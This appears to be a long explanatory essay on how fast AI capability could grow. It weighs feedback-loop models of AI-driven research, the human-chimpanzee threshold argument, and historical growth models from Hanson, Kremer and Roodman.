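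A related worry is that many algorithmic improvements may work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* is fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further does nothing. Some past progress seems to have depended on scale. However, researchers may have looked for methods that suit large scales because they expected more hardware every year, and AI systems doing research with a fixed supply of hardware would have reason to look for different ones.

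Hardware can improve too. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research that help each other, together with an economy that spends part of its growing output on more research. Feedback loops that are each too weak to cross the threshold can cross it together. For example, suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.6% and hardware progress by 0.5%, and a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.6% and software progress by 0.5%. Each field alone is at 0.6, well below the threshold, but when both improve by 1%, both speed up by 1.1%, which is above it.

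In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues matched to trends in AI progress, output reaches infinity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other fields. The simulation starts with software research fully automated, so this result is consistent with the finding that the loop is subcritical today. But loops that run through the economy are slow. New chip factories take years to build, so hardware is more likely to restart a software loop that has stalled than to keep a fast one going from month to month.

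### The time each cycle takes

All these models treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system cannot help with research until people or other AI systems have designed, trained and tested it, and the main training of the largest models can take months. In August 2026 Ord showed that this delay changes what the models predict for singular growth, which is growth whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

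In the model d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, all growth faster than exponential is singular, but this is a feature of that particular formula. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* ln(*A*) and *A* starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. This is far faster than any exponential, but *A* has a finite value at every date. Growth is singular if the total time *A* takes to climb through all successive levels is finite, and for *A* ln(*A*) that total has no limit. Growth that is faster than exponential but not singular is rare among continuous models, because even a slightly higher power of *A* makes growth singular.

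If AI improves in steps that each take a year, its level can't become infinite at a finite date, even under a rule that would make it infinite if improvement were continuous. Under the formula d*A*/d*t* = *A*², with *A* starting at 1 and time measured in years, *A* reaches infinity after one year. If each generation of AI instead takes a year to build the next, and adds *A*² to the level all at once, the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. No rule for the size of the steps can make this sequence infinite at a finite date, because only finitely many steps happen before that date and each adds a finite amount.

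Singular growth therefore requires the steps to get shorter. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose that AI does the research needed to double the speed of computers, and that the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. The doublings finish at years 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on, with infinitely many finished by year 4.

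Ord proves that growth in a process of this kind is singular if and only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, and capability must eventually pass every level, though the gain from each cycle can be small and can even shrink.

For example, if the first cycle takes one year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, so growth would not be singular even if capability were multiplied by an astronomically larger number in each cycle than in the last. Yet a million cycles would take only about 14 years. If the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n*^1.01 years instead, the total is finite, and growth is singular even if the *n*th cycle adds only 1/*n* to capability. But the total is about 101 years, and capability would rise very slowly for nearly all of that time. Whether growth is singular is therefore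 a poor guide to how much it matters, since the first process would be far more dangerous than the second, although only the second has a singularity.

In Solomonoff's example, growth becomes exponential if generation times stop falling. Suppose no doubling can take less than an eighth of a year, or about six and a half weeks. By year 4, when the original formula reaches infinity, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. By year 5 they are 16,384 times as fast, and their speed still multiplies by 256 every year.

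Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a minimum. A new method of manufacturing chips can take decades to develop, and a better way of training models takes months. An AI system can revise the software tools around it in seconds, but that improves only a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would soon run out unless the model itself improved too. If an explosion happens, he expects growth to be exponential at first, at the pace of human research, then to accelerate as AI shortens the development cycle, become exponential again at a much faster pace once the cycle can shrink no further, and finally level off. On this view, growth would normally be faster than exponential for a time without becoming singular. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) likewise finds that the length of the development cycle limits how fast a supercritical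 loop can grow.

The result also holds if AI improves continuously rather than in separate steps. This may be more realistic, since AI companies run many overlapping projects and make small improvements every week. Ord considers a continuous model in which the speed of progress depends on the level AI had reached some time earlier. If that delay is fixed, AI's level can still grow faster than any exponential, but it cannot reach infinity in a finite time, because each gain needs some minimum time before it can contribute to the next.

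The theorem weakens forecasts that rely on the date of the infinity, but it has little effect on estimates such as Davidson and Houlden's, which concern a limited number of years of progress. Their broad conclusions held when they changed their model so that part of each software improvement goes into shortening the training of the next AI system. The threshold at *r* = 1 also remains. Above it, progress accelerates until the generation time reaches its minimum or the returns get worse.

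An accelerating trend does not prove that growth is hyperbolic, meaning that it would reach infinity at a finite date. If a capability measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, someone using the standard model would infer hyperbolic growth and calculate that date. Ord notes that if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would follow roughly e^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months, which is finite at every date. To tell the two apart, a forecaster would have to know how short the time between AI generations could become, and Ord suggests that AI companies report their generation times for this reason.

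He also points out that AI research could become dangerously fast without crossing any threshold. If AI simply made all research ten times as fast, the curve of progress would keep its shape, but each year would bring advances that would otherwise have taken a decade.

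## The argument from humans and chimpanzees

Forecasts about AI that improves AI depend on guesses about how much more a slightly better mind can achieve. Evolution provides one real case. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago, and since then one lineage has built cities and spacecraft while the other still cracks nuts with stones. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that intelligence has at least one threshold effect. Their argument, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, has five steps:

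1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same parts, and the main difference in their anatomy is that human brains are three or four times larger.
2. Brains in the human lineage grew gradually.
3. Humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees, and this gap opened quickly by the standards of evolution.
4. A modest and gradual change in brains therefore had an enormous effect on what their owners could do, which is a threshold effect.
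5. If this can happen with humans, it can probably happen with AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that human and chimpanzee brains have some differences in wiring, and that the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, is more developed in humans. But they point out that humans have no extra "engineering" module that would explain their ability to reach the moon. They picture our ancestors taking millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to finish the trip.

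### Brain size and neuron counts

Size alone is a crude measure of a brain. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, but according to *The elephant brain in numbers*, its cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, has only 5.6 billion neurons. The same paper gives about 8 billion for chimpanzees, 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans, and 1 to 3 billion for macaques and baboons. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, gives a human average of 16 billion in the cortex, about twice the chimpanzee figure, and 86 billion in the whole brain. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, the whole human brain has about three times as many neurons as that of a gorilla or orangutan.

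In other respects, the human brain is what one would expect of a very large primate brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that it has the expected mass for its number of neurons and the expected share of them in the cortex, and that only the total number of neurons is remarkable. The prefrontal cortex may also fit this pattern. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* finds that it holds only 7.6% of human cortical neurons, close to the 8% in comparable areas of a mouse's cortex, though the researchers had not yet compared it with that of other primates.

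The extra neurons may not have required a large genetic change. The cells that produce neurons multiply by dividing in two, so one more round of division doubles the final number of neurons, and a threefold increase takes fewer than two more rounds. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that the human brain may be large partly because small changes in gene regulation prolonged its growth before birth.

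However, counting neurons cannot detect rewiring. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews evidence that the frontal lobes of hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, began to take on a more human organisation after about 1.7 million years ago. The changes affected the part that contains Broca's area, which is important for speech. So human and chimpanzee brains have similar parts and proportions, but they differ in organisation as well as size.

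Differences among people also make it hard to believe that neuron count explains the whole gap. In three studies that counted people's cortical neurons, the highest count was 2 to 2.5 times the lowest. That ratio is at least as large as the one between an average person and a chimpanzee, yet no two healthy people differ nearly as much in ability as a person and a chimpanzee do.

### How gradually hominin brains grew

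The earliest hominins had brains of around 350 millilitres, and by the late Stone Age the human average had reached 1,499, according to the review *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combines 14 earlier studies into a record of 233 fossils from the past 3.2 million years. The overall trend implies that brain volume doubled about every 1.7 million years. At that rate, an average brain volume of one litre would increase by about 0.01 millilitres per 25-year generation.

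Researchers disagree about how steady this growth was. When Gingerich grouped the fossils into periods of 100,000 years, he found little change until two million years ago, growth for the next 500,000 years, little change again until about 700,000 years ago, and then growth until about 10,000 years ago. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls species by species and accounted for body size. Because the dates and family relationships are uncertain, they repeated the analysis on a thousand versions of the data. They found that brains grew within species, and faster in later ones, which contradicts an older view that brains grew in short bursts separated by long periods without change. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* had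 already found that the growth accelerated. But *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* concludes that the growth was neither smooth nor gradual, because brain size often did not change.

Neither possibility refutes the threshold argument. Even the shorter of Gingerich's two periods of growth lasted about 20,000 generations, so the record shows changes in the rate of growth but no jump that could explain a sudden leap in ability.

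### What apes and toddlers can do

The argument assumes that larger brains made individual humans far more capable. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested a version of this assumption on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children should have outperformed the apes on every kind of task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on social tasks if humans evolved mainly to learn from each other.

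Each participant spent three to five hours over several days on the same set of tests. The physical tasks included keeping track of hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using tools. In the social tasks, participants had to follow someone's gaze, understand gestures or solve a problem after watching someone else solve it.

On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time and orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, children were right about 74% of the time and both kinds of ape between 33% and 36%. The chimpanzees beat the children at using a stick to reach a reward and at adding quantities together, while the children were better at several tasks that required working out a cause before acting.

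At two and a half, a child's brain has reached about four-fifths of its adult size, which makes it well over twice as large as a chimpanzee's. Yet the children did no better overall than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks. This is surprising if a larger brain is better at everything, but not if much of its benefit comes from learning from other people.

The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's minds were still developing, so the results do not show that adult humans are no better than apes at reasoning about physical objects. Herrmann and colleagues think adults have many abilities that apes lack, but that they acquire them largely through their early social skills. Human experimenters also gave all the tests, which may have helped the children read gazes and gestures, although the apes had grown up in close contact with people.

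### When the gap opened

Cumulative culture is knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) tried to date its origin by counting the steps in making stone tools. Scientific American gives the examples of a 2.6-million-year-old sharpened flake from Ethiopia, which took three steps, and a blade from Finland, about 10,000 years old, which took 19.

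Paige and Perreault compared these counts with what is possible without cumulative culture, using the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, stones worked by modern people with no experience, and flakes struck at random. According to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), all of these took between one and six steps. So people with modern brains, but no one to teach them, made nothing more complex than the oldest known stone tools.

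The table sets Paige and Perreault's step counts beside Gingerich's periods of brain growth and some of the inventions that Key lists.

| Years ago | Steps to make a stone tool | Brain size | Inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million | 1–6 | Little change, then growth from 2 million | Sharp stone flakes |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4–7 | Growth until 1.5 million, then little change until 700,000 | Hand-axes, bone tools, control of fire |
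| Since 600,000 | 5 to about 18 | Growth until about 10,000 | Wooden structures, spears, standardised blades |

Brains grew in two periods, but tools became much more complex only in the second. This roughly fits a threshold effect, in which similar changes in the cause have a small effect at first and a large one later. But the evidence is thin, because the dates are uncertain by tens or hundreds of thousands of years, and wood, hide and speech rarely leave traces. More complex tools may also have favoured larger brains instead of resulting from them.

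Hominins seem to have passed on the skill of making stone tools for more than a million years before it became much more complex. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that hominins ever lost the skill.

Other evidence suggests different dates for the change. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) listed 103 Stone Age practices and judged the simplest kind of teaching that could have sustained each one. They concluded that hominins could explain things to each other openly by 600,000 years ago, perhaps with gestures and speech, but that the crucial period for modern language was between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. Their scores are partly judgement calls, and they changed 12% of them after consulting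 other experts, mostly by a single point. Key notes that hominin anatomy suggests an earlier origin for complex language than the tools do. If there was a single threshold, researchers still disagree about its date by hundreds of thousands of years, even in hindsight.

The comparison with chimpanzees also leaves out every species in between. Key counts up to 15 hominin species that lived during the period of the earliest widespread stone tools, all of them now extinct. If *Homo erectus* were still making hand-axes, the change from chimpanzees to humans would look less abrupt.

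Farming, writing and industry came even later, within roughly the last 12,000 years. Over about that period, according to Gingerich, human brains shrank slightly, so the most striking part of the gap opened while brains were not growing. This suggests that shared knowledge was what grew, and that the brain was only one of the conditions for its growth. The threshold argument can still hold, because a process past its critical threshold can keep growing without any further push, as the neutron count in Fermi's pile did.

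### Copying accuracy as a threshold

Inaccurate copying limits how much a culture can hold because people have to reinvent whatever their teachers failed to pass on, according to *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity*. Suppose one person in each generation learns a skill from one person in the last, and copies it correctly with probability *f*. The chain then lasts for 1/(1 − *f*) people on average, the same formula as for the length of a subcritical chain of neutrons. Raising *f* from 90% to 95% doubles the average from 10 to 20 people. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses this example, from work by the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

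With only one pupil for each teacher, every skill eventually dies out unless copying is perfect. Suppose instead that each toolmaker has two pupils, and a pupil succeeds only by copying all *m* steps of a procedure correctly. A toolmaker then has 2*f*^*m* successful pupils on average, where *f* is now the chance of copying one step correctly. The skill can last only if this number is at least one.

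| Chance of copying each step | Average chain for a one-step skill with one pupil | Longest lasting procedure with two pupils |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 people | 3 steps |
| 90% | 10 people | 6 steps |
| 95% | 20 people | 13 steps |
| 97% | 33 people | 22 steps |
| 99% | 100 people | 68 steps |

In this simple model, copying accuracy has to rise only from about 90% to 96% to go from the six or seven steps of early tools to the 18 of later ones. Each procedure has its own accuracy threshold, but the culture as a whole has no single threshold, because the longest procedure that can last gets steadily longer as copying improves. A small improvement in copying can therefore have a large effect without any sudden change.

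An overall threshold can appear if knowledge also improves the ability to learn. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) simulated 50 groups that each started with ten individuals. Larger brains made survival harder but could hold more knowledge, which made survival easier. Individuals could learn by themselves, from a parent or, later, from more knowledgeable members of the group. Brain size and the tendency to learn from others could evolve.

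Muthukrishna and colleagues predict that a species will come to rely heavily on learning from others only if copying is accurate enough compared with what individuals can work out for themselves. Under some narrow conditions, knowledge and brain size can then keep increasing together, because more knowledge supports larger brains, which can learn and store more. But learning from others is of little use until they know something worth learning. These obstacles could explain why cumulative culture is so rare in nature. The process can also reverse, with a species that depends on culture evolving smaller brains if its copying becomes less accurate.

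Experiments on people support part of this account. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* describes studies in which people made paper aeroplanes, baskets or hand-axes, each learning from those before them. Designs were more likely to keep improving when people could teach or talk, and in larger or partly connected groups. But the participants were modern people who already had language, and nobody can measure how accurately early hominins copied each other. The simulation shows how gradual changes could lead to runaway growth, but when this happens depends on its assumptions about the disadvantages of larger brains and the value of knowledge.

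### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano accepts that human abilities grew very fast by evolutionary standards, but he doesn't think we can infer much about AI from this. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave offspring in its present surroundings. For a chimpanzee, this has little to do with technology, science or passing on knowledge. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could therefore have gone unused for a very long time. Once such abilities began to help animals leave offspring, selection could improve them quickly.

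Christiano adds that intelligence is very valuable to groups of humans, but selection acts on individuals, who barely benefit from passing on their knowledge. In his view, evolution gradually improves whatever it is selecting for, but other traits can change extremely fast. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so he expects it to improve more steadily. Defenders of this argument compare evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra. The student improves at algebra suddenly, because years of physics have already taught much of the mathematics needed, but would have improved gradually by studying algebra from the start.

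The fossil record is consistent with selection changing direction. Based on Gingerich's data, the typical change in brain size from one generation to the next was more than a thousand times the long-run average, so most changes must have cancelled out. Brains could have grown much faster if selection had consistently favoured larger ones. Püschel and colleagues also found that trends varied in strength between species, which they take as evidence against a single, constant pressure for larger brains.

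AI Impacts also infers from Christiano's reply that someone selecting for human-like success could probably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat worse. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on an Indonesian island, is a partial example. Gingerich treats it as a small-brained outlier from the lineage that led to modern humans, and archaeologists have found stone tools with its remains. But its ancestors may have had larger brains, so it does not show that a small-brained species could have first developed toolmaking.

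Ngo replies by weighing three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture. He gives a 45% chance that the main reason is the one Christiano's argument needs, that selection did not directly favour cultural skills. He gives a 40% chance that such skills are not very useful until an animal's other abilities are close to human, and a 15% chance that they are too complex to evolve before then. In either of the last two cases, even a breeder selecting for culture from the start might see little benefit for a long time and then a rapid gain. Ngo also doubts that selection would have failed so completely to favour a useful form of culture, because many animals evolved to help others to their own detriment despite the same conflict between individual and group, perhaps by helping relatives first.

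The disagreement is clearer in a thought experiment where breeders select monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano's supporters would expect steady improvement, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting progress about as uneven as in human evolution. Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulation cannot show which expectation is right, because the individuals in it were selected for survival and reproduction, not for building a civilisation.

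Ngo then argues that AI developers may miss simple and powerful changes too. Most AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a discouraging analysis of them in *Perceptrons*. Ngo suspects that nobody would have predicted how much cultural learning would benefit chimpanzees before seeing an example of it. An overlooked idea could also become more powerful as computing power grows. Suppose a new training method would double a system's ability with today's computing power, but multiply it by ten with a hundred times as much. The later developers find the method, the larger the jump in ability will be. If more computing power instead makes clever ideas less necessary, its growth will make progress smoother. Ngo thinks this used to be the case but is becoming less so.

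Developers may not be selecting for quite the right thing either, since they train AI systems on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the skills carry over to other work, as they did with GPT-3. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar objection and adds that evolution moves in small steps, so a rapid change in ability along its path is at least weak evidence that small changes to a mind can have large effects.

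Christiano's supporters reply that developers don't have to find every simple change, because even clumsy developers will get gradual improvement in usefulness if they keep choosing the more useful system. This is a fair answer when the next improvement brings some immediate benefit, but it works less well when a change brings almost nothing until other abilities are in place, because developers then have no reason to keep it. Ngo gave only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue all the simple and powerful changes. However, he described his estimates as very rough, and the exercise moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

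### Culture that AI already has

If cumulative culture explains most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, an ape that became able to absorb human knowledge would gain enormously. But AI systems can already absorb this knowledge. Companies train language models on a vast amount of human writing, so the models begin with much of what people have learned over thousands of generations.

Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human case is no evidence for a sudden leap in AI. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died, because genes do not record what an animal learns. Culture removed this bottleneck, so knowledge could grow at the speed of learning instead of the speed of evolution. AI research has never had an equivalent bottleneck. Developers save their trained models, reuse their methods and data, and build each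 system on what they learned from the last.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of this. They write that there is "no guarantee" that language or science will act as a critical threshold for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. They also admit that nobody knows what the human threshold was. It may have been communication, a grasp of abstract concepts, a combination of several abilities or something nobody has thought of. They suggest that AI may have different weaknesses, such as poor long-term memory, and that fixing the last of these could bring a sudden gain. This is the argument from a missing component, and the comparison with chimpanzees adds little to it.

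Size alone is also unlikely to be a threshold for AI. By Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, OpenAI's largest language models grew 1,200-fold in about four years, from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 to an unofficially estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. That equals between five and six successive increases as large as the one from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. If every such increase caused a comparable leap in ability, the leaps would be obvious by now, though a later increase might still matter more than the earlier ones. AI Impacts adds that if more hardware generally brought very large gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it by the time they approached human-level AI, so they would have little left to add suddenly.

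AI systems can learn from human culture without adding much to it by themselves. Unlike people, they can pass on what they know perfectly, because developers can copy a trained model exactly. If they could also reliably turn what they learn in use into knowledge that later systems build on, they would have a cumulative culture of their own, with much shorter generations than ours. Whether it would grow quickly depends on the strength of that feedback loop, which researchers would have to measure in AI systems because evidence from stone tools and apes can't establish it.

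The evidence mostly supports the argument's premises about brains, since human and chimpanzee brains are broadly alike and hominin brains grew without any known jump. Humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees, but much of that gap reflects what groups of people achieve by sharing knowledge, and it widened most after brains had stopped growing. A threshold effect in the combination of brains and culture is therefore plausible, while one in individual intelligence has much weaker support. The inference to AI is weaker still. The human case shows that gradual changes in minds can lead to a transformation, but it is a single case, and any species able to discuss the question would have a similar transformation in its past. It gives no reason to expect the same threshold in AI, and very little information about where a different one might be.

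## Transitions in the history of life and of the economy

The rise of humans is one of several occasions when growth or change became much faster. People in the takeoff debate also cite the origin of life, the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Together these cases could be better evidence than any one alone, but only if we know how abrupt each was and have a good reason to group them.

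### Bursts of change in the fossil record

In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed that evolution usually follows a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. They argued that most species change little for millions of years, and most change happens in short bursts, when a small, isolated population splits off and becomes a new species. Earlier palaeontologists had mostly attributed the lack of intermediate forms to gaps in the fossil record.

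These bursts are short only by geological standards, since one may take tens of thousands of years. If an animal that breeds once a year doubles in size over 30,000 years, its average size grows by about 0.002% per generation, too little for an observer to notice. But in a cliff that preserves one layer of fossils for every 50,000 years, the small form can appear in one layer and the large form in the next, with no intermediate forms.

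Punctuated equilibrium is therefore a theory about changes in the rate of evolution, and it doesn't require a jump from one generation to the next. Biologists still disagree about how common the pattern is, but where it holds, a long period without change is poor evidence that the next period will also be stable.

### Major transitions and the first replicator

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight changes that made more complex life possible. In many of them, units that had reproduced separately began to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells combined into the complex cells of animals and plants, and single cells formed bodies. Several transitions, including the last, human language, also changed how living things pass on information.

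Maynard Smith and Szathmáry chose these events for what changed, regardless of how fast. Estimates of when complex cells arose differ by hundreds of millions of years, so nobody knows whether that transition was abrupt. The list shows that evolution has repeatedly produced new kinds of organisation, but it provides little evidence about how fast they arose.

In a post from his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky used an even earlier event, the appearance of the first replicator. He argued that for billions of years the universe had contained only things that formed by accident and lasted. A star that burned for longer did not make later stars more like itself. Then a molecule, or perhaps a circle of chemicals that each helped the next to form, began to copy itself. A few copying errors made copying work better, and those versions spread and varied in turn, so for the first time a search could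 build on its earlier successes.

Yudkowsky thought nobody could have predicted this by extending earlier trends, because nothing like it had happened before. To predict it, someone would have had to work out what such a molecule could do, and he doubted he would have managed that himself. He thought an AI able to redesign itself would be a comparably large break.

He also pointed out that mass would have been a misleading measure of the change. A single mountain probably outweighed all the early replicators. If someone had replaced tons of them with a few dozen modern cells, the total mass of life would have fallen, even though life would have advanced by billions of years of evolution.

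The first replicator started a new kind of process, but it is a poor example of a fast takeoff because life is at least 3.5 billion years old and the oldest animals are only about 600 million years old. The first replicator may be a better precedent for one competitor eliminating the rest. Hanson, who accepted most of Yudkowsky's account, noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every rival on Earth. Farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, which he attributed mainly to knowledge leaking more easily between competitors.

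### Hanson's exponential phases

Hanson preferred to compare AI with changes in economic growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he modelled world output over the past two million years as a series of phases, each with a constant doubling time. He used 54 estimates of world output, most derived from population estimates. The table gives his preferred version of the model, from a revision in 2000.

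| Phase | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140-fold |

The late date for industry comes from the way Hanson joined the phases. He combined the old phase's output, *x*, and the new phase's output, *y*, as (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). The larger *a* is, the more sharply growth switches to the new rate. In his best fit, *a* is 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry. The growth rate took about 2,400 years to go from 10% to 90% of the way from the foraging rate to the farming rate. The same part of the change from farming to industry takes about 430 years and is only half finished in 2020. Each of these periods is shorter than the doubling time of the phase before it.

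One explanation Hanson considered is that a faster kind of growth is impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, which would be a payoff threshold. He also suggested that a new phase may exist on a small scale long before it affects the total. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output still took about a century to double.

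Hanson calculated that if the next speed-up is as large as the earlier ones, world output will double about every one to two weeks. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he gave a range of a week to a month, based on past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times. However, dividing the 15-year doubling time he quoted for the present economy by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. His range of a week to a month requires industrial growth to reach its six-year doubling time first.

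Hanson thought machines with human-level intelligence were the most likely cause of a new phase. Wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so replacing human labour would affect the whole economy, while even a spectacular advance in mining or transport would affect only a small part of it.

### One accelerating curve

The economist Michael Kremer offered a different explanation in 1993, in which growth speeds up continuously because more people produce more ideas. In a simple version of his model, a population *P* with technology *A* produces *AP*^*α*, where *α* is below 1 because land is limited. Population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence, so *P* rises in proportion to *A*^(1/(1 − *α*)). Everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, so technology grows at a rate *gP*, where *g* is a constant. Population therefore grows hyperbolically, at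 a rate of *gP*/(1 − *α*), which doubles whenever the population doubles.

Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that Kremer tested the idea on estimates of world population from a million years ago to 1960. He found that a 1% larger population went with a growth rate about 1.2% higher. Earlier, in 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of population data, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population did not stay on that curve, as its growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half.

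Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to world output. His main data begin in 10,000 BC with 4 million people producing $400 each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and end in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. In his model, the growth rate is *sy*^*B* + *δ* plus random shocks, where *y* is world output, *s* is a constant and *δ* allows for depreciation. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero and accelerates if *B* is positive. Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half.

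Most of the historical output figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the paths that Roodman simulated with the fitted model. Starting from output in 2019, the median simulated path reaches infinity in 2047. Roodman saw this as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow explosively or collapse, rather than as a literal prediction.

The model fits less well when it is used to predict. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman fitted it to the data up to each date and simulated the next step. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated paths, and since 1990 it has repeatedly been low relative to the simulations. If the model were right, such errors would be scattered at random. Roodman concluded that growth in the nineteenth century probably broke with the past.

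### The same record read in two ways

When Roodman plots output on suitable scales, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as "gentle ripples" on a straight line, but in Hanson's model they are the two most important events in economic history. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also notes that the last 10,000 years of output can be called continuous, because they follow one trend, or discontinuous, because industry appeared suddenly on the scale of millennia. The number of breaks depends on the curve the data are compared with, as it does for the tonnage of British warships.

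The two curves also suggest different futures for AI. Without the random shocks, Roodman's curve has output doubling in about 9 years from 2019, then in 6, 4, 3 and 2 years. A four-year doubling finishes well before the first one-year doubling, so this counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. Christiano described AI as "just another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth we are currently experiencing".

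A new growth phase of the kind Hanson expects would probably fail the test for a slow takeoff. Suppose output is growing by 3% a year when a phase with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks begins, and the transition is as gradual in Hanson's formula as the one from farming to industry. Output would then rise by only about 38% in the four years before its first one-year doubling. The takeoff would count as fast even though the new phase had existed on a small scale for years.

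Recent growth fits neither Roodman's curve nor Hanson's preferred model well. On Roodman's curve, output in 2026 is about 68% above its 2019 level, while growth of 3% a year would make it only 23% higher. In Hanson's preferred model, growth is still speeding up towards a six-year doubling time, but there is no sign of that acceleration either.

Davidson offers an explanation for why growth stopped accelerating in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. If ideas get harder to find, growth accelerates only while higher output leads to a larger population, which finds more ideas. In the modern era, people began having fewer children as they grew richer, which broke that link. AI could restore it, since a richer economy could build more AI workers. On this account, the historical curve is a guide to what happens when higher output can produce more researchers, but it can't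 be used to determine whether AI will be able to do researchers' work.

### Whether the early data can decide

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argued that the early data are too weak to support a long hyperbolic trend. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted a curve to population estimates up to 1700, the exponent corresponding to Roodman's *B* was between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's estimate but includes both steady exponential growth and a moderate acceleration. Garfinkel put little weight even on this result because the data were so poor.

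Hanson's data have similar problems. He used an estimate that half a million people were alive at some time between a million and 500,000 years ago. Roodman found that the population density and land area behind this estimate give 9.65 million people, and the estimate's author agreed that there was probably a mistake.

Roodman's early output figures also depend on his assumption that income per person rose and fell with population, which he used to fill gaps before 1500. But incomes in Europe seem to have risen after the Black Death killed much of its population. He tested for errors by lowering all his figures and then by raising them, changing the oldest most, and the median date of infinity moved only to 2050 and 2043 respectively. These tests cover only errors that all run in the same direction. If some early estimates are too high and others too low, the shape of the curve could change.

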